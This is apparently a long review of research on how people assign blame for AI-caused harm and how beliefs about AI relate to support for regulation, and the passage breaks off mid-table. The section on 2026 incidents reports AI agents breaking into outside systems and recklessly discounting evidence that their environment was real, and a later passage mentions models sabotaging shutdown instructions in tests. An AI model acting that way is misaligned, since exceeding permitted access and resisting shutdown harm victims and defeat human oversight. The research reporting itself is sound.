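In this example, the person blames the company more than before, but the company's share of the blame falls from 60% to 50%. A researcher who saw only the shares might conclude that the AI had become a scapegoat.

Dividing points doesn't determine who loses them, however, and Joo found that the company lost more than the programmer did. Joo suggests that a company's role is easier to overlook because its structure is complicated, whereas a programmer is obviously involved in what the AI does. The difference could also be arithmetic, because if people shrink every other party's share in proportion, whoever starts with the largest share loses the most points.

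Separate blame ratings for an AI and its maker suit questions about public opinion, because people can be angry at both at the same time, or boycott a company whatever they think of its product. For questions about court damages, participants should instead divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%, since the parties are splitting a single loss.

Most studies that measure blame for AI and for humans separately give little support to the idea that people blame humans less when they blame AI. Dawtry and Callan's participants blamed the manager responsible for safety equally whether a robot or a machine had caused the accident. In their third study, 282 people read about an armed military robot that killed a girl during a raid. They blamed a more sophisticated robot more than a simpler one (3.53 versus 2.95 out of 7), but blame for the commanding officer was 5.0 in both cases, and blame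 for the robot's operator did not change reliably.

In *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues, 2024), participants used an AI app to classify photographs of mushrooms as edible or not, then imagined that a friend had fallen ill from a mushroom the app had approved. Among the 501 participants in the second study, those who blamed the AI more also blamed its developers more (r = 0.63). A general habit of giving high ratings probably doesn't explain this, because how much people blamed the AI was uncorrelated with how much they blamed themselves (r = 0.01). People seem to have thought of the app and its developers as belonging together.

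Kneer and Stuart draw the opposite conclusion from their potato experiment, arguing that people shift blame from a robot's owner to the robot as it becomes more sophisticated. Participants thought the company had acted more wrongly and more recklessly when it used the simplest version of the robot, Jarvis, but the difference in blame fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Judging the company more harshly in that case is also reasonable without any scapegoating, because it is more careless to put a robot in charge of chemicals if it knows nothing about human health.

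People may excuse one party when another is at fault, whether or not a machine is involved. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) asked 628 people across three studies about humans and machines that each acted independently in driving, medicine and war. People blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether human or machine. In the third study, blaming one party reduced blame on the other, regardless of which was the machine. If this pattern holds generally, a company would be blamed less when its AI is at fault, much as it would when an employee is careless.

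### What jurors do with the AI's share

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied how mock jurors divide fault when AI causes harm. Under American law an AI system can't be a defendant, so a jury has to assign all the fault to people and companies. The researchers recruited 199 Americans online and taught them what counts as legal fault. Each then judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. At first they could divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company that provided the AI and the AI itself.

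About 36% of the jurors who passed the attention checks assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. They did so more often in the two cases where the company had also contributed to the harm (40% and 37% of verdicts) than in the other two (16% and 10%). This fits the mushroom study, in which blame for an AI and its developers rose together.

The researchers then told everyone that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three parties. Three jurors who had given identical first verdicts on the leaked manuscript reassigned the AI's 15% differently.

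| Verdict | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The remaining juror without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The juror who gave the company 55% treated the AI's fault as the company's. The juror who gave it 47% enlarged everyone's share in proportion, as happens when the AI's column is removed (40 out of 85 is 47%). The juror who cut the company's share to 30% moved fault onto the victim and the user. If the loss were $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share, the victim would be entitled to $75,000 under the third verdict instead of $90,000 under the first.

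Of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) gave the victim or the user some of the fault that the company would have borne if it had absorbed the AI's whole share. This figure is high partly because it includes verdicts that only enlarged the remaining shares in proportion. After Nguyen and colleagues allowed for that, 26 of 95 verdicts (27%) still moved extra fault to the victim or the user. This is better evidence of scapegoating than Joo's shares, because the shift is larger than a proportional increase would produce. But every juror heard that the AI could not bear fault, so there was no comparison group who simply judged the case twice, and some of the 26 jurors may just have changed their minds.

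Nguyen and colleagues suggest making companies and users who handle generative AI carelessly jointly liable, so that a victim could recover the full award from any of them. Other rules would also protect victims from the way jurors divide blame. The European Union, for example, will apply strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, to AI products released from December 9, 2026.

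Jurors' blame of the AI was only weakly related to the agency (ρ = 0.12) and experience (ρ = 0.11) they saw in AI, and both rank correlations could be due to chance. This appears to contradict Joo, but Joo asked about the mind of the AI in the story, whereas Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems jurors used in daily life. Someone may think that a chatbot that helps with email has no mind but that an agent that deletes a company's files made a decision.

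### Which people get the blame

Which humans people blame for AI harm varies from story to story, so it makes little sense to ask whom the public blames in general. *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Fosso Wamba, 2022) includes three experiments on whom people hold responsible when there are several possible culprits. The experiments involved a death, a minor injury and harm to a company. In one, participants imagined picking a mushroom and giving it to a friend. They blamed themselves (4.74 out of 7) and the AI (4.63) more than the developers (4.27), and the friend least (3.70).

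Carro and Lagnado also ran a version of the bank story that included the AI's developer. In one condition, the developer knew from its own tests that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, it hadn't run the tests. In both, participants rated the developer at around 80 out of 100 for cause and for blame. Although they rated each party separately, adding the developer lowered the blame on the user, while the blame on the AI hardly changed.

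Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that observers blame a human more for an AI's mistake if the AI has a manual mode that lets the human take control. They do so even if the human had no time to use it, as in a crash of a self-driving car. The researchers link the extra blame to the thoughts that the human helped to cause the accident and that it could have gone differently if the human had taken over. People still want a manual mode, even when the AI is more efficient and the manual mode costs extra. A company that adds one for safety may therefore also shift blame from itself to its customers.

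### Would believers in programmed rules blame programmers?

No published study appears to have tested the prediction that people who believe AI follows programmed rules will blame programmers. Researchers would have to measure or change that belief and then ask about blame. Nearly all the experiments instead vary how much of a mind or how much freedom the AI has. Joo's participants didn't blame the programmer reliably less when they saw more of a mind in the AI, but Joo did not ask them how they thought it was built.

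The closest evidence comes from the explanations given by Nguyen and colleagues' jurors. One who blamed an AI for deleting business files wrote that "it can only do that if the parameters from the deployer allow it to". The same juror gave the AI less fault in the manuscript case because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that". Another juror, who gave the AI 65% of the fault in the deletion case, saw it as having acted "without checking with anyone first" and did not separately blame the company. These two jurors seem to have had different ideas of who controls an AI. The first juror's comments fit the programmed-rules belief, but they also fit an accurate understanding, because companies do train AI agents and set their permissions.

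The manual-mode experiments indirectly support the prediction. People blamed a human more when they could imagine that human preventing the accident, and the programmed-rules belief makes it easy to imagine a programmer writing a different rule. Someone who knows that training sets the weights may find no such decision to imagine changing. They might then blame the developer less, because nobody chose the behavior, or more, because the company released a system that nobody fully understood. Carro and Lagnado's participants were no more lenient with the developer who had skipped the tests than with the one who had ignored the results. This fits the second possibility, but the story didn't say how either developer had built the system.

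Two studies changed what people knew about an AI's workings. In the first mushroom study, 410 participants used the app with or without pictures explaining its verdicts. The pictures highlighted the parts of the photograph that mattered most and showed similar examples. People who saw them blamed the AI less afterwards (3.72 against 4.15 out of 7, d = 0.25) but did not blame themselves significantly more. In the second study, Mara and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation separately, and none had a reliable effect on blame. The combination in the first study may have worked better than any single explanation, or the first result may have been due to chance. The explanations covered why the app gave each answer, not who or what had determined its behavior.

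Carro and Lagnado split the bank-robbing AI into an LLM, which worked out the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. When the AI chose to hack the bank, participants blamed the tool more than the LLM (79 against 70 out of 100). They gave the user a blame rating of 28, compared with 50 from participants who had read about a single AI. Describing the AI's parts separately may have spread the blame across them. But the two groups came from separate experiments, and ruling out other differences between them would require random assignment.

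A direct test would show all participants the same harmful chatbot answer and randomly tell them either that programmers wrote the chatbot's rules or that it learned from text in ways its makers can't fully trace. The researchers would need to check that participants believed the description, then ask them to rate the blame of the programmers, the company and the AI separately. They could also describe the company's testing as equally thorough in both versions, since participants might otherwise be judging the company's carelessness.

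### Is it a mistake to blame a machine?

Stuart and Kneer report that philosophers find it "patently absurd" to blame robots. Blame usually presupposes someone who could have understood that the act was wrong and refrained from it. Blame is also meant to avenge harm and deter more of it, and Dawtry and Callan point out that blaming an unfeeling machine does neither. On this view, the many people who blame AI are confused about minds.

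When laypeople blame an AI, they may mean that it caused the harm, as a driver blames the brakes. Several findings support this. Participants in the second mushroom study rated the AI 4.63 out of 7 for blame, but only about 2 out of 5 for having a mind, and lower for free will or intention. Seeing a mind in the AI had almost no direct correlation with blaming it (r = 0.01), though Mara and colleagues argue for an indirect link, because people who saw more of a mind also held the AI more responsible for its actions. In Dawtry and Callan's first two studies, the measure of blame included a statement that the robot "caused this accident to happen", so it partly measured judgments of cause.

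Causation can't be the whole explanation, however. Carro and Lagnado asked about cause and blame separately. When the user ordered the hack, participants gave the AI 62 points for causing the loss but only 47 for blame, so they distinguished the two. Dawtry and Callan left out the statement about cause in their third study and still found that participants blamed the more sophisticated robot more. Stuart and Kneer let participants say that a robot "knew" the risk only in a metaphorical sense, but most didn't.

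Many people may mean something in between, that the system should have been good enough to avoid the harm. One participant in the mushroom study blamed the AI because it "must consider even more aspects of these mushrooms". That is a reasonable complaint about a product, even one without a conscience, and it doesn't excuse the developers, whom another participant blamed because they "must check their app".

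Stuart and Kneer found that participants were less willing to blame an artificial agent when it caused harm than when it only risked harm. They suggest that when there are real victims, people want a human to answer for the harm. But in their Jarvis experiment, which used a similar story, the outcome made no significant difference to how much participants blamed the robot (p = 0.42), so the finding needs more evidence.

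Philosophers also worry about the opposite problem, a responsibility gap in which no human seems to deserve the blame for what a learning machine does. If programmers had written every rule, it would be easy to trace a harmful act back to them, but developers cannot predict everything a neural network will do. Carro and Lagnado's participants still blamed the developer heavily, even when the AI had chosen the crime.

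### After the break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computer systems, giving the public a real case much like the bank story. Anthropic's own account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), attributes the incidents to both people and models. It reports that a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet during a test, although they had been told they were in a simulation. It also judges that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Participants in the fertilizer experiments attributed the same guilty mental state, recklessness, to a robot.

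News coverage presented the agents as culprits but also criticized others. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes bipartisan criticism of the US government's limited response. A reader could easily blame the agents, the companies and the government together, and a question that asks for a single culprit would hide this.

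Pollsters have since asked about the pace of AI development. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center in Chicago, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). No poll appears to have asked whom people blame for the break-ins. The answers about pace don't show this, because someone who thinks the agents chose to attack and someone who thinks the companies were careless could both want AI to slow down.

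## Surveys that link beliefs to support for regulation

Americans support more regulation of AI by wide margins, which makes it hard to tell whether their beliefs about how AI works are related to that support. A belief can help explain who supports a policy only if enough people oppose the policy.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania recruits its panel by random sampling. Its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 US adults surveyed in February and March thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, while 26% chose "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". In June and July, 68% of 1,320 adults chose "too little", according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the rise is within the margin of error.

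The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, got higher figures when it polled 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on June 10 and 11. The table shows what people had to judge in the summer polls, including several questions from the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Pollster | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | How much the government has done so far about AI regulation | 68% too little |
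| AI Policy Institute | The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 86% agree |
| AI Policy Institute | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it | 82% agree |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards or a ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66% standards, 21% ban |
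| AI Policy Institute | A ban on AI more powerful than today's or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | Federal national-security testing of the most capable models | 59% support |

The 86% and 68% figures measure different things. Some people tend to agree with any reasonable-sounding statement, so questions that ask for agreement usually produce higher figures than questions that offer a choice of answers. The institute also described its mandatory standards as rules that would stop people from using AI to make bioweapons, which few voters would oppose. The Annenberg question has a weakness too, because people can think the government has done too little without having any particular law in mind.

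Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose "too little" in the second Annenberg survey (80% to 58%), but the parties differed by only five points on the off switch. The Annenberg question asks people to judge what the government has done, which Democrats may judge more harshly under a Republican president.

Heavy users of AI want regulation nearly as much as non-users do. In the second Annenberg survey, 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month thought the government had done too little, compared with 70% of light users and 63% of heavy users. Expectations differed much more, with 54% of non-users but only 29% of heavy users thinking that AI would have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years. Many heavy users therefore want more regulation even though they don't expect AI's impact to be negative.

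### Who supports slowdowns and bans

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) combines many facts about each respondent in one statistical model to find out what kind of person supports the strictest AI policies. The data come from a supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which 1,099 US adults completed between May and July 2023.

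Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three were about slowing AI development through public campaigns or government regulation. The other three were about banning AI smarter than humans, data centers large enough to train such AI, and the development of sentience in robots or AI. Average support was 4.79 for slowdowns and 4.71 for bans, both a little above the midpoint of 4.

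Some of this support came from a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Respondents rated both "I support" and "I oppose" government regulation that slows AI down. A person with a consistent view would give ratings that add up to 8, such as 6 and 2. The averages were 4.90 for support and 3.40 for opposition, which add up to 8.30, so some people leaned toward agreeing with both.

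Bullock and colleagues then predicted support in three steps. They started with demographics, politics and exposure to AI, which explained only 6% to 8% of the variance. They next added three kinds of trust, and finally perceived risk, measured as average agreement that AI is likely to cause human extinction and may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. For each predictor, the table shows how many standard deviations higher or lower support was when that predictor was one standard deviation higher and the others stayed the same.

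| Predictor | Slowdowns, without risk | Slowdowns, with risk | Bans, without risk | Bans, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | +0.49 | – | +0.59 |
| Variance explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

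Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for bans. A person one standard deviation more worried than another scored about one point higher on the seven-point scale, where support for bans had a standard deviation of 1.63 points. The finding is partly circular, because someone who has just agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction has nearly answered whether to ban AI smarter than humans. Bullock and colleagues also point out that their data cannot show causation.

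The paper concludes that people who trust the government more are more supportive of regulation, but this link appears only when comparing people with the same levels of trust in AI companies and in AI systems. Without that adjustment, trust in government was unrelated to support for slowdowns (r = −0.05) and for bans (r = −0.01). The adjustment matters because people who trust governments tend to trust companies too, and trust in companies is associated with opposition to slowdowns.

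Bullock and colleagues measured trust in government with three questions, two of which were also about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When they used only the question about trust itself, the adjusted link shrank to 0.09, and the unadjusted link was clearly negative (r = −0.28 for slowdowns). People can also want rules without trusting the government to write them well. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 67% of US adults distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies to manage it responsibly.

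The study's most important limit here is that its model includes no measure of how people think AI works or how much of a mind they see in it. Someone could rate AI as dangerous because they think nobody wrote its rules, that it has a will of its own, or that companies are greedy, and the data would look the same in each case. The study therefore can't show whether beliefs about AI help explain why people see a risk.

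### Knowing about AI in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey included a measure of knowledge and asked how far people agreed that AI "requires regulation". Average agreement was 5.28 out of 7, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. The United States averaged 5.40.

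People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity rated the need for regulation 0.63 points higher than people who saw it as more of an opportunity, after adjustment for country, demographics, politics and trust. But the simple correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation was only 0.11. One reason is that support did not rise steadily with perceived risk. It was lowest among people in the middle, who saw AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity. They may care little about AI, or they may pick the middle answer to every question.

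People with high knowledge of AI rated the need for regulation 0.26 points (about 0.16 standard deviations) higher than others. About 23% of people counted as having high knowledge, which required knowing that face recognition uses AI, that Anthropic is an AI company and that deepfakes are a feared consequence of AI. These questions test whether people follow the news. Someone who knows all three facts may still think that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, so the study does not show that people who understand how AI works are more likely to support regulation. Education had a larger link with support than knowledge did, with a difference of 0.66 points between the highest and lowest levels.

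Trust in government and trust in technology companies had no significant link with support, unlike in the AIMS model. The questions may explain the difference. Someone who trusts AI companies can easily agree that AI requires regulation, since the companies often say so, but will find it harder to support a law that slows those companies down. All the predictors explained about 15% of the variance in support, compared with 46% in the AIMS model. This is partly because the risk and policy questions match more closely in AIMS, but it also suggests that a broad question about regulation doesn't distinguish well between people with different views.

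### Tested knowledge, experience and optimism

A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, has come closest to linking understanding of AI with policy views. People who scored high on its knowledge questions were more accepting of the idea that advanced AI is risky and called more strongly for heavily regulated development. Low scorers were also concerned, but they supported rules less strongly and were more willing to take guidance from AI companies.

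Frequent users, self-described experts and people who work in technology had views similar to those of people who scored low on the knowledge test. They supported regulation but were more open than high scorers to involving technology companies. Researchers who ask people to rate their own knowledge may therefore reach the opposite conclusion from researchers who test it.

Lundgren and Tallberg found something similar in an exploratory analysis. Their knowledgeable respondents preferred safety to innovation about as much as everyone else did, but more strongly preferred rules made by governments to rules made by technology firms. In both surveys, more knowledgeable respondents were less willing to leave the rules to the industry. Neither survey shows whether knowing how AI works causes this reluctance, or whether it arises because people who follow news about AI also follow news about AI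 companies.

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024 and found that people who had used tools such as ChatGPT were less concerned about AI. Users' support for developing AI further was also an estimated 0.86 points higher on a seven-point scale. People who trusted science more were also more supportive. Once the model included these attitudes, being a Democrat or a Republican made no significant difference to support for development.

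Palm and colleagues also asked how far people agreed that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before they release more AI applications, which is close to what safety campaigners want the public to think. People who agreed more strongly were only slightly less supportive of developing AI. Each step up the seven-point agreement scale went with 0.07 points less support, or less than half a point across the whole scale. People could agree with this demand for caution and still want the technology, which fits the findings on heavy users in the Annenberg survey.

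Palm and colleagues did not ask about regulation, so their results can't show who supports it. They also told everyone at the start that AI is the ability of computers "to learn and act like humans". This definition could encourage the belief that AI has a human-like mind just before people rated their concerns, one of which was that robots might become conscious.

In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of earlier surveys, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) concluded that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it but can also be more worried about certain risks or uses. The finding that knowledge goes with optimism is therefore compatible with the finding that it goes with support for regulation.

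### Little room left to explain

The effect of any belief on support for a policy is harder to detect when most people support the policy. Suppose that people who hold the database belief have two-thirds the odds of supporting a policy that other people have. If 50% of the others support it, 40% of the database believers do, and researchers would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 90% of the others support it, 86% of the database believers do, and researchers would need about 900 people in each group.

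People with different pictures of AI can also support the same policy, such as an off switch, for different reasons. Someone who thinks of AI as a database or a set of programmed rules may support one because any machine should have an off switch and it seems to have no downside. Someone who sees a mind in AI may support one because that mind could turn against us. A third person may have read that some models have sabotaged shutdown instructions in tests. The AI Policy Institute didn't say what the switch would be, and it notes that experts use the term for anything from restricting access to specialized chips to cutting the power at a data center. These three people might disagree strongly about which of those measures to adopt.

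But the ceiling is lower for some questions than for others. Nearly a third of the second Annenberg sample did not choose "too little". In the first, 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country thought the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive one. So a belief could still affect these answers if it changes how people expect AI to turn out. The AIMS questions on bans leave even more room for such an effect, because the average answer was close to the midpoint and answers varied widely.

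If beliefs about how AI works don't predict agreement that AI "requires regulation", the reason may be that nearly everyone agrees. If they don't predict support for a ban either, it is more likely that they matter little.

### When regulation has a price

Asking people to choose between options reveals differences that general questions miss. Lundgren and Tallberg did this in a conjoint experiment. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war, and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied randomly in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

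People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its aim was safety rather than innovation. The choice between governments and firms made a difference of only about three points, as did the choice between national and international rules. Because the proposals' features varied at random, these differences are causal effects. The safety effect was 22 points in the United Kingdom, 21 in Germany and 17 in the United States, but only three in India and one in China, where it could be due to chance.

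People who saw AI as risky had a much stronger preference for safety than those who saw it as an opportunity, and so did people who thought its consequences for society were unpredictable. But when asked generally whether AI requires regulation, people who saw it as unpredictable were, if anything, slightly less likely to say yes (r = −0.07). Seeing AI as unpredictable was linked to a preference for safety only when people had to weigh safety against something else they wanted.

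Perceived unpredictability is the closest measure in these surveys to the campaigners' point that developers can't promise what a neural network will do. But respondents were judging AI's consequences for society, not the behavior of a system. And because only the features of the proposals were randomized, not people's views of AI, a cautious temperament could explain why someone both finds AI unpredictable and prefers safety.

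*AI Governance*, a report by the AI policy nonprofit Fathom, shows how support for a policy changes when it involves a trade-off. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, pollsters asked 2,036 people in January and February 2026 to rate 20 principles for a good future with AI. They then added trade-offs to the principles, and finally had people choose between competing positions. Support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it required the United States to give up some control.

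Child safety also became more divisive. Although 90% thought it important to verify that AI products for children are safe before children use them, people split when asked to choose between verification before launch and faster release with continued monitoring. But Fathom reports that people still put accountability and verification first when told that these could create liability risks for companies or slow innovation. These drawbacks affect companies, or progress in general, and people may accept them more readily than harm to their own job or country.

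Support for regulation can depend as much on the alternative offered as on the price. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% preferred to ban data centers in their area when the alternative was data centers with no rules specific to AI. Only 38% chose the identically worded ban when the alternative was data centers with safety rules and job protections. The institute interprets support for bans as a refusal to leave AI unregulated, which fits these numbers. If so, finding that many people who see a mind in AI support a ban would not show that they want to stop AI, since they might accept strict rules instead.

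A majority still chose some form of oversight in all eight ways the institute asked about it, with support between 59% and 78%. People seem fairly sure that they want rules but much less sure which ones, so beliefs about AI have more room to affect which rules they choose than whether they want any.

It is less clear how firmly people hold these views. The second Annenberg survey included 1,241 people who had answered the first one four months earlier. Their answers to the two surveys correlated at 0.64 on whether AI will be good for the country and 0.55 on new data centers, which suggests that many people have a general leaning but no fixed opinion. Opposition to new data centers also rose from 49% to 61% between the surveys. The center did not give a correlation for the question on regulation.

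Unsteady answers also make the links between beliefs and policy views look weaker than they are. Suppose people's answers to each of two questions correlate at 0.6 with their own answers a few months later, and the changes are random. A true correlation of 0.30 between the two would then appear as 0.30 × √(0.6 × 0.6), or 0.18. Searchlight's survey made people choose an answer about how chatbots work, and some were probably guessing, which would weaken a correlation in the same way.

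### A comparison that nobody has published

No published analysis appears to have compared the policy views of people who hold different beliefs about how AI works. The AIMS survey measures risk and trust, Lundgren and Tallberg tested awareness of AI, and Palm and colleagues measured experience and general attitudes to science. The Future of Life Institute's survey comes closest with its knowledge score, but a low score doesn't show which mistaken belief a person holds. This matters because believing that AI follows programmed rules and believing that it has a human-like mind should lead to opposite views on slowing AI development.

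Searchlight's public file is the obvious place to start because it contains the same people's answers about how chatbots work and about their attitudes to AI. About 1,035 respondents chose the database answer and 644 chose word prediction. The margin of error on the difference between groups of that size is about five points, or somewhat more after weighting. An analysis could therefore detect a large gap in support for a policy but could easily miss a small one, especially on a question that most people answer the same way.

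A new survey could do better by asking about policies, such as a slowdown, that divide people and on which different beliefs about how AI works should lead to different views. Researchers would also have to compare each policy with a realistic alternative.

Adjusting for perceived risk could remove the effect researchers are looking for, as adjusting for AI use could in the studies of trust. Researchers should first compare people who have different beliefs but similar politics, education and trust in companies, then add perceived risk to see how much of the difference in support for regulation it accounts for. If the difference disappears only after perceived risk is added, beliefs about how AI works may influence policy views by changing how dangerous AI seems.

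## Experiments on support for safety policy

To test whether beliefs about AI influence policy views by changing how dangerous AI seems, researchers could randomly assign people to receive different descriptions of AI, then ask how dangerous they think it is and which policies they support. Few have done this, and most of them either varied how much of a mind AI seemed to have or told people about the harm it could do. The one organization that tested explanations of how AI works has published no results on policy.

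### An assistant with and without a mind

The most direct test is *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026). Its experiments were designed to separate two abilities that stories about AI usually combine: autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, and sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. These correspond roughly to agency and experience, so the experiments concern beliefs about AI's mental capacities rather than about how it works. Two of the researchers, Janet Pauketat and Jacy Reese Anthis, also worked on the survey analysis in which perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for bans.

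Three pilot studies with 374 Americans examined what laypeople mean by "autonomy" and "sentience". In the first, 124 people defined the words, linking autonomy to independence, freedom, decisions and control, and sentience to feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. In the second, 100 people ranked abilities by how well they fitted each word. They put free will high on both lists, which shows how hard the two ideas are to separate. In the third, 150 people tried out the descriptions the researchers planned to use.

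In the four main experiments, 2,702 Americans read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarizes information. Each description gave seven facts and a short example about a cool breeze. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when the breeze came and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing math. The version without autonomy stayed off until somebody needed a calculation. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze, and the version without sentience felt nothing. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

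Participants rated how autonomous, sentient and mind-like Corion was, and then answered questions about AI in general on a seven-point scale. Three of these questions measured perceived harm, such as whether AI may harm future generations, and three others measured support for bans on advanced AI, such as a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated Corion's autonomy at 75 when they had read that it was autonomous and at 12 when they had read that it wasn't. The corresponding ratings for sentience were 69 and 6. The table gives the effect size (d) of each description on answers about AI in general. The figures for Experiments 3 and 4 were calculated from the published test statistics, and "close to zero" means a difference of less than 0.07 that could easily be due to chance.

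| Experiment | People | Corion described as | Perceived harm | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomous | +0.28 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| 2 | 256 | Sentient | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomous | +0.24 | Close to zero |
| 3 | 741 | Sentient | Close to zero | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | Autonomous | +0.11 | Close to zero |
| 4 | 1,451 | Sentient | Close to zero | Close to zero |

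Experiments 1 and 2 each varied one ability, while Experiments 3 and 4 varied both, so that Corion was presented as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as autonomous made AI seem more harmful every time but never reliably changed support for bans.

Pauketat and colleagues call the effect of sentience on policy preferences inconsistent because it was positive in one experiment, negative in the next and absent in the last. They suggest that the news may have changed people's reactions, since Experiment 3 took place after the release of ChatGPT. The wording could also be responsible, because Experiment 3 presented facts under the headings "autonomy" and "sentience", and a Corion that was sentient but not autonomous may have clashed with people's idea of sentience. The researchers removed these labels for Experiment 4, but the original effect did not return.

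Chance is a simpler explanation than perceived autonomy for why a sentient Corion raised support for bans in Experiment 2. Weighted by the number of participants, the three effects of sentience on support for bans average about −0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.08 either way. People in Experiment 2 also saw the sentient Corion as more autonomous (d = 1.64), which could have raised their support for bans. But an autonomous Corion never reliably raised that support, and neither did one that was both autonomous and sentient in Experiments 3 and 4.

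### Why more fear did not mean more support for bans

The results for autonomy are surprising because people who saw more harm in AI also supported bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58 in the four experiments. If seeing harm causes support for bans, a text that raises perceived harm should also raise support, but only by about half as much. In Experiment 1, perceived harm rose by 0.28, so support for bans should have risen by about 0.14. It rose by 0.12, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 254 people.

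In Experiments 3 and 4 the expected increases were about 0.11 and 0.06, again within the margins of error. Fear of AI may therefore still affect policy views, but these experiments show that a page describing an AI as autonomous changes fear too little to have a visible effect on support for bans.

Corion was also only weakly connected to the policies. Participants read about this one office assistant and then judged policies for all advanced AI, including an unrelated ban on AI-enhanced humans. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that beliefs about one AI's abilities may have little effect on policy preferences.

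Believing that AI is sentient may also push people in opposite directions. Participants who read that Corion was sentient agreed more that AIs deserve respect and fair treatment, although the difference on one of the two measures fell just short of significance in Experiment 2. Someone who thinks AI can suffer might support a ban on building more of it or object to a policy that seems hostile to it. The story about an unfair boss could have encouraged sympathy for Corion, especially among participants who read that it had feelings.

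Pauketat and colleagues also combined all 42 effects from the four experiments in a meta-analysis. On average, describing Corion as sentient changed people's reactions by 0.90 standard deviations, and describing it as autonomous changed them by 0.70. These averages cover seven outcomes, including how autonomous and how sentient Corion seemed, which the descriptions affected most. They include no separate estimate for policy, so they don't show that a belief in AI sentience strongly affects support for bans.

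### Defining AI as pattern-finding

The FrameWorks Institute, the nonprofit that advises campaigners to explain AI as a computer process, came closer to testing beliefs about how AI works in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (May 2026).

In a pilot study, 250 people first defined AI in their own words. Their answers fell into four themes: AI imitates human intelligence, people design and program it, it is computation, and it is a sentient and autonomous being. Participants then rated nine statements about AI, read one of five randomly assigned definitions, and rated the statements again. All five definitions described AI as a way of finding patterns or connections in large amounts of data, and one added that AI lacks awareness or consciousness.

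Understanding improved after people read a definition, and 21% said their understanding had changed. But everyone in the pilot read a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice. The institute also counted "AI can develop a consciousness" as a misconception, although many experts consider it an open question.

The main experiments took place in three survey waves between July 2022 and March 2023, with 7,867 American adults. Each participant read one of 32 short messages or no message at all. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about four months before the surveys ended, so most participants probably had little experience with chatbots. Only one message mentioned ChatGPT by name.

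Several messages changed people's understanding, usually by a few percent compared with people who had read nothing:

| Message | Belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
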